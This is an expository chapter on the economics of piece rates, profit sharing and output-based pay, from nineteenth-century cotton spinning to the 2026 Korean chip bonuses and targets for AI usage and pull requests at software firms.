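Big Foot made work shoes and boots in two unionised plants in the American Midwest. By the mid-1980s, foreign competition threatened its survival, and consultants advised it to find a niche and organise production around teams. Management thought its piece rates were an obstacle to this. In April 1990, the firm began moving one plant to continuous flow, in which workers trained for several tasks pass shoes along quickly instead of building up piles of half-finished ones. The conversion took two and a half years.

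Managers had not expected productivity to fall as much as it did, and they had to schedule up to ten hours of overtime a week. The savings came from elsewhere:

- **Inventories.** The firm held fewer materials and half-finished shoes, and used less material for a given output.
- **Monitoring.** Each plant cut six inspectors' jobs, and a third of the company's supervisors took early retirement.
- **Wages.** New recruits started on a lower hourly wage.
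- **Injuries.** The cost of insuring workers against injury dropped sharply, as did the number of union grievances.
- **New styles.** The range grew from 106 styles in 1985 to 187 in 1996, and the firm introduced 13 new ones a year instead of six.

According to *Productivity down, costs down?* (Monthly Labor Review, 2005), piece rates made quality inspectors necessary, but the usual measure of productivity, output per shop-floor worker, left them out. The measure therefore made piece rates look cheaper than they were.

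Big Foot promised its existing workers an hourly wage based on their piece-rate earnings over the 26 weeks before their department switched. Every extra shoe in those weeks raised a worker's pay for years, and Helper and colleagues treat the period as one of unusually high effort. This suggests that workers had been holding back effort under ordinary piece rates, as the ratchet effect predicts. Simply comparing weekly production just before and just after the switch would also exaggerate the fall in output, so Helper and colleagues allow for those weeks separately.

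The differences between the two firms fit the theory fairly well. Safelite could trace a faulty windscreen to one person. At Big Foot, many people worked on each shoe, the styles kept changing, and much of the value came from work that nobody counted (the multitask problem).

Neither record isolates the effect of pay. Lazear can compare fitters who had switched to the piece rate with fitters who had not yet switched in the same month. This controls for changes the new managers made everywhere at once, but not for changes they may have made branch by branch along with the piece rate. Big Foot introduced its new layout, wider product range and time wage together, and the wider range might have raised profit under any pay scheme. Freeman and Kleiner accept this and argue that firms rarely change one such policy alone. Both firms also chose their new scheme because they expected it to suit them,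 so a firm picked at random would probably gain less from adopting either scheme.

### Injuries

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that workers on generous piece rates were "very apt to overwork themselves". Bender, Green and Heywood (2010), in *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury*, tested the idea with surveys of 34,044 private-sector employees in Europe from 2000 and 2005. Among those on piece rates or similar productivity payments, 14.4 per cent reported that their work had injured them, compared with 7.5 per cent of the others.

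Piece workers are more likely to have manual, repetitive factory jobs, which are dangerous under any pay scheme. But a gap in injury rates of about 5 percentage points remains after Bender and colleagues account for differences in industry, occupation, country and exposure to hazards such as vibration and heavy lifting. They find no similar pattern for profit sharing or for bonuses based on a manager's judgement, neither of which rewards speed as directly.

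The survey covered each person only once, so it cannot show whether the same person would be safer on a time wage. People who mind danger least may choose piece rates, which would make piece rates look more dangerous than they are. People who can work fast without getting hurt may also choose them, which would have the opposite effect. The survey also left out anyone whose injury had ended their working life, so it could undercount serious injuries.

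Studies of particular trades mostly link piece rates to more accidents or greater physical effort. Bender and colleagues cite a study of Swedish loggers who moved from piece rates to hourly pay, and who had significantly more accidents under piece rates. Another study found that American lorry drivers paid by the hour had fewer accidents than those paid by the mile, even after accounting for distance driven. In Canada, researchers who measured tree cutters' heart rates found that piece workers pushed themselves hardest on easy ground, where they could earn money fastest.

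If piece rates cause injuries, part of piece workers' extra pay is compensation for danger. An employer comparing a piece worker with a machine should add the cost of injuries to the piece rate. Where insurance or the state pays for injuries without charging dangerous employers more, piece workers will look cheaper than they are.

### Why piecework declined

IZA's *The rise and fall of piecework* reports that the share of skilled and semi-skilled workers in British engineering on piece rates rose from 54 per cent in 1926 to 74 per cent in 1942. By 2001–05, only about 1 per cent of machine operatives in similar industries received any piecework pay, even when tips are counted. In American manufacturing, according to Helper and colleagues, the share of workers on piece rates fell from about 30 per cent in the 1930s to 14 per cent in the 1980s and less than 5 per cent in 2003.

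Piecework peaked in wartime, when conditions suited it. Factories made the same munitions and aircraft parts for years, so an agreed rate lasted. They also hired many inexperienced people and split skilled jobs into narrow tasks that were easy to count. Workers could easily find other jobs, so the threat of dismissal did little to discourage slacking, while piece rates gave the fastest workers a reason to stay.

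After the war, the long production runs ended and employers had to set new rates for new products. Suppose agreeing on a rate takes $600 worth of managers' and workers' time. That adds 0.6 cents to the cost of each part in a run of 100,000, but 60 cents in a run of 1,000, which is a quarter of the workshop's $2.40 rate. Leaving an old rate in place can cost even more, because piece workers then receive the whole gain from any machine that makes the job faster.

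Many British employers avoided recalculating piece rates by giving piece workers and time workers the same cash raise each year. This gradually eroded the relative reward for piecework. For example, if a time worker earns 100 and a piece worker 116, raising both by 100 over several years cuts the gap from 16 per cent to 8. Piece workers' hourly earnings were in fact higher than time workers' by an average of 16 per cent in 1926–42 and by 8 per cent in 1965.

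A car-parts maker that Helper and colleagues call Small Parts ran into the same difficulty decades later. It had paid piece rates to people who sat at separate machines and made parts whose designs seldom changed. By the late 1990s, it was modifying about 50 products in a typical year. Its controller wrote that employees avoided new products, and that the firm could introduce them only by offering "loose", or overgenerous, rates. The firm also automated much of its assembly. Groups of six to eight people now worked around a shared line, where some stations ran without a worker and the slowest person set the pace for everyone. Individual piece rates no longer made sense, so the firm replaced them with gain-sharing. Output per worker and the use of materials both fell, much as at Big Foot. Pay also fell for most of the workers who had been on piece rates.

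At Small Parts, automation helped to end individual output pay, whereas the theory is about how output pay affects automation. What happened there was probably common. IZA cites a study of 37 American manufacturing industries in which the median share of workers on time rates rose from 75 per cent in the 1960s to 82 per cent in the 1970s. The study's two main explanations were that machines increasingly set the pace of work, and that performance standards were expensive to revise when technology changed quickly.

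Teamwork had a similar effect in American clothing factories. Under the old system, each machinist sewed one seam for a piece rate, and bundles of half-made garments waited between steps. In the 1980s and 1990s, some factories gave whole garments, or large parts of them, to small teams. These factories could then fill retailers' orders faster and hold less stock, but they could no longer easily tell who had produced what. Group bonuses largely replaced the piece rates.

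Some of the decline in piecework happened because industries moved abroad. Employment in American shoe making, where nearly 90 per cent of workers had once been on piece rates, fell by 88 per cent between 1966 and 2001 as production moved to countries with lower wages. Piecework has grown in India and China, especially in clothing and footwear, where workers have little power to bargain over rates. Its decline in rich countries is therefore weaker evidence against it than the percentages suggest.

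### How the cotton lists divided the gains

The piece-rate lists of the Lancashire cotton industry, described earlier as a guarantee against rate cuts, largely settled in advance how workers and employers would share the gains from faster machines. The two main lists divided these gains differently, so comparing them offers a rare chance to see whether the division affected investment.

The spinning mule drew out and twisted hundreds of threads at once, each on its own spindle. By 1813, Bolton, which spun fine yarn, had a list that set one price per pound for spinners' work on each grade, whatever the size of the mule. Huberman reports that the average mule in fine spinning grew from about 144 spindles in 1790 to 600 in the 1820s. Employers complained that spinners would take the entire gain from longer mules, leaving little reason to invest in them. Spinners replied that long mules were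 harder work. After a bitter strike in 1822–23, the employers won a list with lower prices for work on longer mules.

A Manchester list of 1829, based on Bolton's, set spinners' piece rate for one grade of yarn at 5 pence a pound on a mule with 300 spindles and 4 pence on one with 468. If output rises in proportion to the number of spindles, the larger mule produces 56 per cent more. The spinner's earnings, before paying assistants, then rise by 25 per cent, while the employer's labour cost per pound falls by 20 per cent.

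The Bolton list made no such adjustment for speed, however. Oldham, which spun coarser yarn, adopted a list in 1872 that worked backwards from a standard weekly wage:

price per pound = standard weekly wage ÷ normal weekly output of that mule

Later versions added a clause that split the gain from running a mule faster between the spinner and the employer. The table shows the effect of a 10 per cent increase in speed, assuming Oldham's split is even.

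| Arrangement | Spinner's earnings | Labour cost per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Bolton list | +10% | unchanged |
| Oldham list with speed clause | +5% | −4.5% |
| Rate cut that restores old earnings | unchanged | −9% |

Between 1876 and 1907, labour cost per pound of yarn under the lists fell by 15 per cent in Oldham and 2 per cent in Bolton. The number of spindles in coarse spinning roughly doubled over the same years. Bolton's rose by 75 per cent between 1882 and 1913, so investment was slower but still considerable where spinners kept more of the gain. A faster mule spreads the cost of the mill over more yarn even if labour cost per pound is fixed, and Huberman argues that Bolton's employers counted on spinners' extra effort to cover that cost. The two towns made different yarns for different customers, so the lists may explain only part of the difference.

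Spinners gained more from rising productivity when stable lists set their piece rates. From 1830 to 1850, when employers cut rates whenever they could, productivity rose by about 2 per cent a year while earnings stagnated. From 1870 to 1913, productivity rose by 1.27 per cent a year and real earnings by about 1.5 per cent. Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, found that spinners at M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester firm, would not raise their output without a share of the gain, so the firm had to accommodate their demand for stable rates.

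The historian William Lazonick gave a less favourable account, in which well-organised unions exploited the lists. As Procter and Toms summarise it, employers still benefited because the lists protected them from price wars and collective slowdowns. Employers also got around the lists by buying inferior cotton, which made the threads break more often. The employer paid the same price per pound, so most of the extra mending fell on the spinner and the assistants.

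The lists did more to delay the switch to ring spinning, the mule's main rival, because employers and spinners would have had to negotiate new terms and learn to trust each other again. In Fall River, Massachusetts, where employers kept cutting rates, mills took up ring spinning smoothly. Huberman concludes that the lists made the mule so productive that it stayed competitive longer than was desirable. Fall River's spinners also moved between jobs more often and had better alternatives, so pay was not the only difference. But the comparison suggests that a trusted piece-rate list can speed up improvements to an existing machine while slowing the switch to a new one.

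### Typesetting by the hour

American printers responded to the linotype by abandoning the piece rate, as Barnett (1926) describes in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*. Until the late 1880s, compositors set newspaper type by hand, and almost all earned a fixed sum per thousand ems, a unit of typeset matter. A linotype operator, working from a keyboard, could set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour, while a hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000.

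In New York in 1891, the printers' union's daytime rate was 40 cents per thousand ems. At that rate, an operator who set 4,000 ems an hour would have earned $1.60 an hour, and the publisher would have saved nothing on typesetting wages. The union instead asked for a time wage and a working day of no more than eight hours, arguing that the work was too new for anyone to know what average output would be. By 1904, New York's daytime scale for operators was 50 cents an hour, so a thousand ems cost 12.5 cents at the same speed.

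Linotype operators received slightly more for an eight-hour day than hand compositors had earned in ten hours. Publishers kept much of the saving from the machines at first, but competition soon forced them to pass it on to customers through larger newspapers and cheaper printing. By January 1904, about 7,500 linotypes were in use in the United States and Canada, and Barnett found almost no direct opposition to them.

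In 15 New York offices that installed 293 linotypes, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968. Many printers were out of work during the depression of 1894–96, especially older men who could not master the keyboard. After 1897, growing demand for print created more jobs than the linotype had replaced.

The time wage removed one obstacle, because publishers did not have to choose between paying four times the old earnings and fighting for a rate cut. But it was not the only reason the change was peaceful. The union insisted that only trained printers operate the machines, and employers mostly agreed because unskilled operators had done badly in trials. Many local unions also negotiated a lower temporary wage for learners, which made it cheaper to retrain existing staff than to hire experts from elsewhere. The football cutters in Sialkot had no such arrangement for the time they needed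 to learn the new die.

Output still mattered. Almost all newspaper offices required operators to set a certain amount of type, despite a union rule against it, and fast operators commonly earned more than the minimum scale.

### Glass blowers who kept their piece rates

Glass bottle makers' unions tried to respond to machines with piece prices alone. In the early 1890s, one of the two unions ruled that workers using a machine that pressed and blew small jars could make no more in a half-day than they ordinarily made by hand, which left labour cost per jar unchanged. The factory owner, D. C. Ripley, stopped making the jars himself and licensed the machine to other firms, all of them non-union. By 1896, the union had agreed to a separate price list for machine work.

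The opposite policy, cutting the price of hand work, did no better against the Owens machine, which drew glass from the furnace and formed bottles automatically. Its makers said in 1906 that labour for a gross of pint beer bottles cost 10 cents on the machine and $1.47 by hand. Blowers averaged roughly $7 a day, so matching the machine's labour cost would have cut their pay to about 50 cents a day. The machine was expensive, which narrowed the gap in total cost, but not enough for hand blowers to compete.

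In 1909, employers proposed halving the piece rates of hand bottle blowers. They argued that high hand wages let an inventor run an experimental machine at a profit until it worked properly, so lower wages would stop such machines early. The union doubted this but accepted cuts of 10 to 20 per cent on the bottles most at risk from machines, and further cuts in 1912 and 1914. Barnett found that the cuts had no appreciable effect on displacement. The number of Owens machines rose from 46 in 1908–09 to 200 in 1916–17, and the number of hand blowers fell from about 9,000 in 1905 to 2,000 in 1917.

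The blowers had more success with semi-automatic machines, which still needed a skilled operator. The union accepted low piece rates on these machines so that they could compete with the Owens machine. As the semi-automatic machines became faster, operators earned more even at the low rates, and the union negotiated better rates for newer models. By 1914, operators earned about as much a day as hand blowers, and by 1917 somewhat more. The number of operators doubled to about 2,000 between 1905 and 1917. Then manufacturers began to install devices that fed the glass automatically, and by 1924 only about 300 operators were left.

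## Profit sharing tried by governments and large firms

Glass blowers accepted lower piece rates but still lost their jobs to machines. Weitzman expected profit sharing to protect jobs better, because a firm would have less reason to lay people off if pay fell automatically with profits. Testing this requires many workers whose pay actually moves with profit, and for a long time Japan seemed the best place to find them.

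### The Japanese bonus

Most Japanese employees receive a monthly salary and two bonuses a year, in summer and in December. Weitzman reported that bonuses made up about a quarter of the average worker's pay in the early 1980s, and that their total typically exceeded companies' pre-tax profits. Japan's average unemployment over the previous 25 years was also the lowest of the major industrial economies.

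But the bonus followed profit only loosely. In the year to March 1975, after the first oil shock, companies' real profits fell by 56 per cent. The average bonus fell from 4.43 months' salary in 1974 to 3.96 in 1975, but because salaries were rising fast, it was worth 5 per cent more in yen than the year before. Toyota had paid about the same number of months' salary every year since 1968, while in shipbuilding and machine tools the bonus could range from nothing to ten months' pay. Only about 15 per cent of companies with explicit bonus agreements had a profit-sharing clause.

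Using figures for 1958 to 1983, Weitzman estimated that when profits were 10 per cent below trend, bonuses were 1.4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. That is what would happen if 14 per cent of the bonus were strictly proportional to profit and the rest were fixed. Since the bonus was a quarter of pay, the part of pay that truly depended on profit was

14% × 25% = 3.5%

A similar calculation from revenue gave 2.5 per cent, and he settled on 3 per cent. By his theory, Japanese firms should hire as if wages were 3 per cent lower. He considered this neither negligible nor a major economic force. In the earlier car-maker example, a firm that had moved a fifth of pay into a profit share could keep all its workers through a 20 per cent fall in what each worker brought in. With 3 per cent of pay shared, it would start laying people off once the fall passed 3 per cent.

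The economists who discussed the paper doubted even this much. Blinder objected to Weitzman's assumption of a nine-month lag between profits and bonuses. If this summer's bonus depends on last year's profit, the firm owes it however badly it is doing now, so the bonus does not make workers cheaper when sales drop. Blinder's own estimates of the part of pay that was truly profit sharing ranged from zero to 6.3 per cent, depending on the form of the equation, though he accepted 3 per cent as a middle figure. Cooper found that changes in American manufacturing wages also closely tracked changes in profits between 1963 and 1984, although the United States is not considered a share economy. Takatoshi Ito said that Japanese bonuses were negotiated, expected and stable, and that overtime, not bonuses, kept employment steady.

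Ito's explanation fits Weitzman's own figure that Japanese firms varied working hours by about 4 per cent in either direction, twice as much as firms in other rich countries. Large Japanese firms also promised their regular employees a job until retirement, and Weitzman admitted that he could not tell whether the bonus made that promise possible or the promise led firms to pay bonuses. Ordinary wage restraint also mattered. Base wages rose by 33 per cent in spring 1974 but by only 13 per cent in 1975, after officials, employers and union leaders had all called for moderation. Weitzman wrote that the bonus was "a drop in the ocean" against a shock of that size.

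### Britain's tax relief

Firms have little reason to adopt profit sharing on their own, so Weitzman wanted governments to subsidise it. Britain did so through the *Finance (No.2) Act 1987*, which let employers register "profit-related pay" schemes that covered at least 80 per cent of the staff in a business or part of one. Employers could leave out people who worked under 20 hours a week and recruits with less than three years' service. The pool of money for employees had to be worth at least 5 per cent of pay at the outset.

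An employer could set the profit-sharing pool as a fixed percentage of profit, or start with a fixed sum and adjust it each year in line with profit. The second method could change pay very little, because the employer was allowed to halve each adjustment. If profits fell by 50 per cent, the pool could fall by only 25 per cent, and a worker who received 5 per cent of pay from the pool would lose 1.25 per cent of total pay.

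By 1995, the *Income and Corporation Taxes Act 1988* exempted profit-related pay from income tax up to £4,000 or a fifth of the worker's pay, whichever was lower. Public employers could not take part, and firms had to meet any legal minimum wage without counting the profit share.

Outram's *PROFIT-RELATED PAY* (1997) reports that take-up was slow at first. Then advisers realised that a firm could cut salaries and hand the money back as tax-free profit-related pay, which they called salary sacrifice. If an employer relabelled £4,000 of a £20,000 salary in this way, a worker paying the basic tax rate, then 23 per cent, would save £920 a year at no extra cost to the employer. The employer could also pay back only £3,600. The worker would still be £520 better off, having previously kept £3,080 of the £4,000 after tax, and the employer would save £400. These sums leave out national insurance.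 The Independent's *The incentive that became a tax dodge* describes this as using the Inland Revenue, the tax authority, to give employees pay rises.

Unlike an ordinary bonus, salary sacrifice reduced the base wage, as Weitzman's plan required. But workers would agree to it only if the money was safe, and Outram reports that a de facto guarantee for employees was a priority in many schemes. With a guarantee, the employer still has to find the full £20,000 in a bad year, so the worker is no cheaper to keep. Accountancy Age's *PW predicts no cuts in relief for PRPs* reports that the accountants Price Waterhouse wanted the Revenue to do more to ban schemes that promised the pay regardless of profit.

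The annual cost of the tax relief grew quickly, from £550 million for schemes registered in 1994 to £1 billion for those registered in 1995 and £1.65 billion for those registered in 1996, according to tentative figures in a ministerial answer in Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament. According to Outram, there were 14,553 schemes by March 1997, and more than four million people stood to lose from the end of the relief.

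The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, announced the end of the tax relief in November 1996. He called it a success that had changed the culture of British business, but said he could no longer justify its cost to the 22 million taxpayers outside the schemes (Hansard, 1996). He talked about motivation and reward but made no claim about unemployment, which was Weitzman's whole reason for a subsidy. The limit fell to £2,000 in 1998 and £1,000 in 1999, and the relief stopped in 2000.

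Employers' plans for pay without the tax relief are a fair test of how much they valued profit sharing for its own sake. Inland Revenue research in 1995 had found that at least a third of employers with schemes would not have introduced them without the relief. In a survey of large listed companies by the accountants Arthur Andersen, 34 per cent planned to return to their old pay arrangements, and firms that had used salary sacrifice were far more likely to do so. Among those that had introduced a genuine bonus, nearly half planned to keep it or replace it with a bonus in shares. The relief therefore left some real profit sharing in place, mostly as bonuses on top of an unchanged wage.

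### Whether sharing firms kept more workers

Economists have to compare firms to learn whether those that share profit treat their workers differently in a slump, because national totals cannot show this. The sharpest test is whether a profit-sharing employer treats the base wage or total pay as the cost of one more worker. Suppose a firm pays £9 an hour in base wage and an average of £1 in profit share. If Weitzman is right, it should employ as many people as an otherwise identical firm that pays a £9 wage, rather than as many as one that pays £10, which would be expected if it looked at total pay.

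Wadhwani and Wall (1988), in *The Effects Of Profit-Sharing On Employment, Wages, Stock Returns And Productivity*, used British company data to test whether profit-sharing firms count total pay as the cost of an extra worker. They could not reject the view that firms do, which contradicts much of Weitzman's analysis. This does not establish that view, since an imprecise estimate may fail to reject either one. They also found some support for the idea that profit sharing raises total pay, as expected if firms add it to the wage instead of replacing part of the wage with it. Higher pay reduces hiring, but productivity also rose, which tends to increase hiring. Wadhwani and Wall concluded that the net effect on employment was small and uncertain.

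Results elsewhere are mixed, and comparisons that look impressive, such as Freeman's layoff figures for American employee-owners, are often hard to interpret. In *Employee Participation in Profit*, a review for the European Parliament, Pérotin and Robinson counted at least 17 million employees in profit-sharing or share-ownership schemes in the European Union's four largest countries, or 19 per cent of private-sector employment. But so few of these schemes put a large part of ordinary pay at risk that it is hard to draw conclusions from them.

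### The South Korean chip makers

The AI boom has produced far larger profit shares than any in Japan or Britain. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, used to base bonuses on economic value added, a measure of profit after a charge for the capital a firm uses. Kim's *SK Hynix "Pay Performance Bonuses Using 10% of Operating Profit"* reports that in 2021, after a dispute with staff, the firm switched to paying bonuses from a pool of 10 per cent of operating profit. An agreement in September 2025 made this formula much more valuable. It removed the cap on bonuses, fixed the formula for ten years and deferred a fifth of each bonus over two years, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Labor and Management Reach Tentative Agreement on 6% Wage Increase*.

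Then demand for memory in AI data centres rose sharply. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for the year. The pool would therefore be 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won ($512,000) for each of about 35,000 employees. By late November, East Money's *SK hynix employees hit the jackpot* (2026) estimated 785 million won each.

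Samsung Electronics agreed to a similar scheme in May 2026. Its staff had received less than a third as much as SK hynix's the year before. The labour minister stepped in personally, and the two sides settled eight hours before a strike deadline. *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (JURIST, 2026) gives the pool as 11.5 to 12 per cent of operating profit, payable only if the company meets performance targets, while *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz* (Nam, 2026) gives it as 10.5 per cent. *Bonus dispute settled with shares, not cash* (Ryu, 2026) reports that Samsung pays the new chip bonus entirely in shares. About 78,000 people, a little over 60 per cent of the workforce, could expect around $370,000 each, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026).

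The deal infuriated the rest of the workforce. South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) describes a 100-fold gap in bonuses between the chip division and the division that makes phones and appliances. A union of consumer-electronics workers went to court to block the deal. Samsung's largest union lost so many members after the talks that it reportedly no longer represented a majority of staff (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). Chip workers probably received more because their division's product was scarce, not because they had become 100 times as productive as their colleagues.

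SK hynix was reconsidering its formula within ten months. Kang (2026), in *SK hynix's '2,964% bonus'*, describes a dilemma between paying trillions of won in bonuses and using the money for investment and shareholders. Management first proposed paying 60 per cent of the bonus in shares, but the production workers voted this down. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that in September 57 per cent of them accepted half in cash and half in shares. Opponents complained that only a year earlier the company had promised to pay cash for ten years, and they formed a new union. This is a company-wide case of the broken promise behind the ratchet effect, although the employer changed the form of the payment and left the 10 per cent unchanged.

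South Korea's government is trying to limit profit sharing, which governments once subsidised. The Korea Times (2026), in *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining*, describes rules under which employers need not negotiate over bonuses set as a fixed percentage of profit. Ministers were also considering a law that would require shareholders to approve such bonuses. Some SK hynix shareholders sued the chief executive for paying such bonuses without shareholder approval.

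### What the Korean formula does to hiring and machines

The company doesn't save an employee's 700 million won bonus by replacing that employee, because it pays a share of profit to the workforce as a whole. Suppose the employee has a salary of 100 million won and a machine could do the job for 80 million a year. Replacing the employee raises operating profit by 20 million won, of which the company keeps 18 million. The 700 million won bonus stays in the pool and goes to colleagues. If the contract had promised 700 million won to each person, the company would save 720 million by buying the machine.

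The formula doesn't protect the job either. The bonus came on top of a full salary, so the company would pay up to 100 million won for the machine, the same as it would with no bonus.

SK hynix employees now have a strong interest in how many people share the profit pool. The company's operating profit per employee is about 7.1 billion won, or $5.2 million, and a new hire who adds less than that to profit lowers everyone else's bonus. If the company hired 1,000 people and profit stayed the same, each existing employee would lose about 20 million won, or $14,500. Moving work to subcontractors would avoid lowering bonuses this way, as long as the subcontractors' staff had no claim on the pool.

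Sharing operating profit can discourage investment, because operating profit is calculated after depreciation but before the cost of capital. Suppose a new production line earns 8 per cent a year on its cost and is financed at 7.5 per cent. After employees take their tenth, the owners keep 7.2 per cent, which is less than the financing cost, so they would do better not to build it. Economic value added, the measure SK hynix gave up in 2021, deducts the 7.5 per cent before employees take their share, so the line would still be worth building. Chip profits were so high in 2026 that few projects can have been that close to breaking even.

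Nam and Sobhan report no change in hiring or outsourcing from the deals. Samsung is building a $1.5 billion chip-testing plant in Vietnam, but construction began before its workers approved the agreement. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that as demands for profit-linked bonuses spread to car makers and heavy industry, unions also asked for protection against AI and automation, so they evidently did not expect a profit share to provide it.

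### A bonus on top of the wage

Weitzman proposed replacing part of the wage with a large profit share. The table compares the car-maker contract from his theory with the schemes that employers actually ran. The last column shows how much less each worker could bring in before layoffs became profitable, assuming the firm had previously hired until an extra worker only just covered the cost.

| Scheme | Pay that depended on profit | Did it replace part of the wage? | Fall absorbed |
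|---|---|---|---|
| Car-maker with a $19.20 base wage | 20% | Yes | 20% |
| Japanese bonus, early 1980s | about 3% | In effect | about 3% |
| British bonus on top of salary | at least 5% at the outset | No | none |
| British salary sacrifice with a guarantee | up to 20% on paper | On paper | almost none |
| SK hynix, 2026 | about 700m won each | No | none |

The entries of "none" assume that workers would have had the same wage without the bonus. That may stop being true if unions accept smaller rises for years because the bonus is so large. Base wages would then fall behind those at other firms, and the Korean schemes would come to resemble Weitzman's. This had not started to happen when the deals were signed, since SK hynix's came with a 6 per cent wage rise and Samsung's with 6.2 per cent. One clause in SK hynix's 2026 agreement allows the company to defer up to 3 per cent of wages when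 it makes a loss, but it still owes the deferred wages, so an employee costs it as much as before.

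## Workplaces where software measures the work or helps to do it

Software now records much office work as people do it, so an employer who does not want to share profit with the whole workforce could instead pay each person by a count of their output, which would cost almost nothing to collect. In 2025, a medical-device company in China tried a similar scheme but counted how often employees used AI rather than what they produced.

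### Two hundred queries a month

The company had built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. In the first month, only 14.8 per cent of eligible employees tried it. The chief executive's office then required about 5,000 people to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target got a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, for repeated misses. The fine equalled one yuan per required query, roughly what an average employee there earns in a minute.

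In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied the logs, which hold the text and time of every query. Within three months, 59 per cent of employees had used the assistant at least once. But 12 per cent of those active in a given month sent exactly 200 queries, and only 5 per cent sent more than 220. Daily use more than doubled towards the end of each month. Using an AI classifier that they checked against human readers, the researchers found that 31 per cent of queries either repeated one the same employee had sent that month or had nothing to do with work. Fifty years earlier, Steven Kerr had described this folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

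The true amount of padding may be higher, because a sensible question about a product counts as work even if the employee never reads the answer, and the logs don't record what people did with the answers.

After employees complained that 200 queries took too long, headquarters halved the target in July, without looking at what they had been asking. It announced the change in a memo that some branches took as an order and others as a suggestion. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched immediately, eight switched by December and 15 kept the old target. Gong and colleagues can therefore compare employees on the two targets in the same month.

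The lower target cut use by 29 queries per employee a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Other work-related queries fell by about three, which could be due to chance. In the eight branches with individual sales records, monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7 per cent.

The sales figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 13 per cent, and it looks large for the time saved. At two minutes each, 29 queries take about an hour a month, or less than 1 per cent of working time. Rushing to fill the quota at the end of the month may have disrupted sales work more than the hours suggest, but the study can't separate this from other explanations.

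The result also does not mean that the company should have had no target. Every branch started with the 200-query rule on the same day, so there is no comparison group without a target, and many people first tried the assistant because of the rule. Branches that halved the target saw a brief rise in first-time users. This makes sense if the fine stayed the same, because each required query then saved an employee two yuan instead of one.

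### Pull requests and releases

The company could have counted what people made with AI instead of how often they used it. Programming is a good place to test this because software already logs each step. A programmer saves work in small batches called commits, then bundles them into a pull request, a proposed code change for colleagues to review. The team later publishes a release, a numbered version of the program.

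In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

A target like this invites people to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and very small ones became rarer. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain from AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues conclude that developers were not simply gaming the count, though they cannot say how much the added code was worth.

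The target did not count code review, and review suffered. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 per cent to 21, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 per cent to 84. The multitask problem predicts this result when a target covers writing code but not checking it. The rate of reversals held steady, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly, but poorly reviewed code can also cause trouble years later.

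The tools were expensive too. Spending on Claude Code, by then the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopters made 180 per cent more commits and about 150 per cent more pull requests, but only 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review the code and launch the product, so faster writing leaves more work waiting at those stages.

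A bonus would therefore have paid very different amounts depending on what it counted. Suppose a developer makes 20 pull requests and two releases a month before using AI. The employer can pay a $1,000 monthly bonus as $50 per pull request or $500 per release. The table applies the average gains on GitHub to these two bonuses and to others that also start at $1,000.

| What the bonus counts | Output with AI, as a multiple of output before | Monthly bonus with AI |
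|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | $17,300 |
| Commits | 2.8 | $2,800 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | $2,500 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | $1,500 |
| Releases | 1.3 | $1,300 |

With the pull-request bonus, the employer pays $1,500 more a month for 0.6 more releases. Each additional release therefore costs $2,500 in bonuses, compared with $500 under the release bonus. At the company with the doubling goal, a bonus of $50 per pull request would have risen from an average of $1,060 a month to $2,215.

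These multiples are averages of each developer's percentage gain. The gains in commits were largest among people who had coded least, so an employer's total bonus bill would probably grow by less than the table suggests. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, so the multiples may overstate the tools' effect.

The release bonus is tied more closely to the finished product, but a team can earn it more often by publishing smaller versions. Developers also need colleagues to review their code before it is published, so the bonus would often have to go to a team, which weakens each member's incentive.

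A bonus per pull request could also encourage automation. By April 2026, the company with the doubling goal labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. If it had paid developers $50 for each pull request, most of the money would have been for changes that AI wrote, and the company would have had good reason to cut the rate or to run the AI itself without crediting a developer. By contrast, developers on a salary cost no more when their output doubles. The employer could also make developers pay for the AI. They would then spend $856 of a $2,215 bonus on Claude Code and keep $1,359, about $300 more than before.

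### Paying for results achieved with AI

In 2026, Omnisend, a marketing-software firm based in Lithuania, began offering employees quarterly raises for using AI in ways that help the business (Lazzaro, *Reward or threat?*, 2026). The raises depend on managers' judgement instead of a count. The firm had already tried games, videos and monthly "AI days" to get people to use AI. Just over half of its 246 employees qualified in the first quarter and received raises of 2 to 4 per cent.

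An employee can qualify for the raise by showing a meaningful saving of time or money, a better business result, or a new way of working that colleagues have adopted. The employee's manager decides whether the evidence is good and how large the raise should be. The finance team, for example, aimed to automate 36 per cent of its invoice processing and reached as much as 85 per cent, and everyone who worked on it got the raise.

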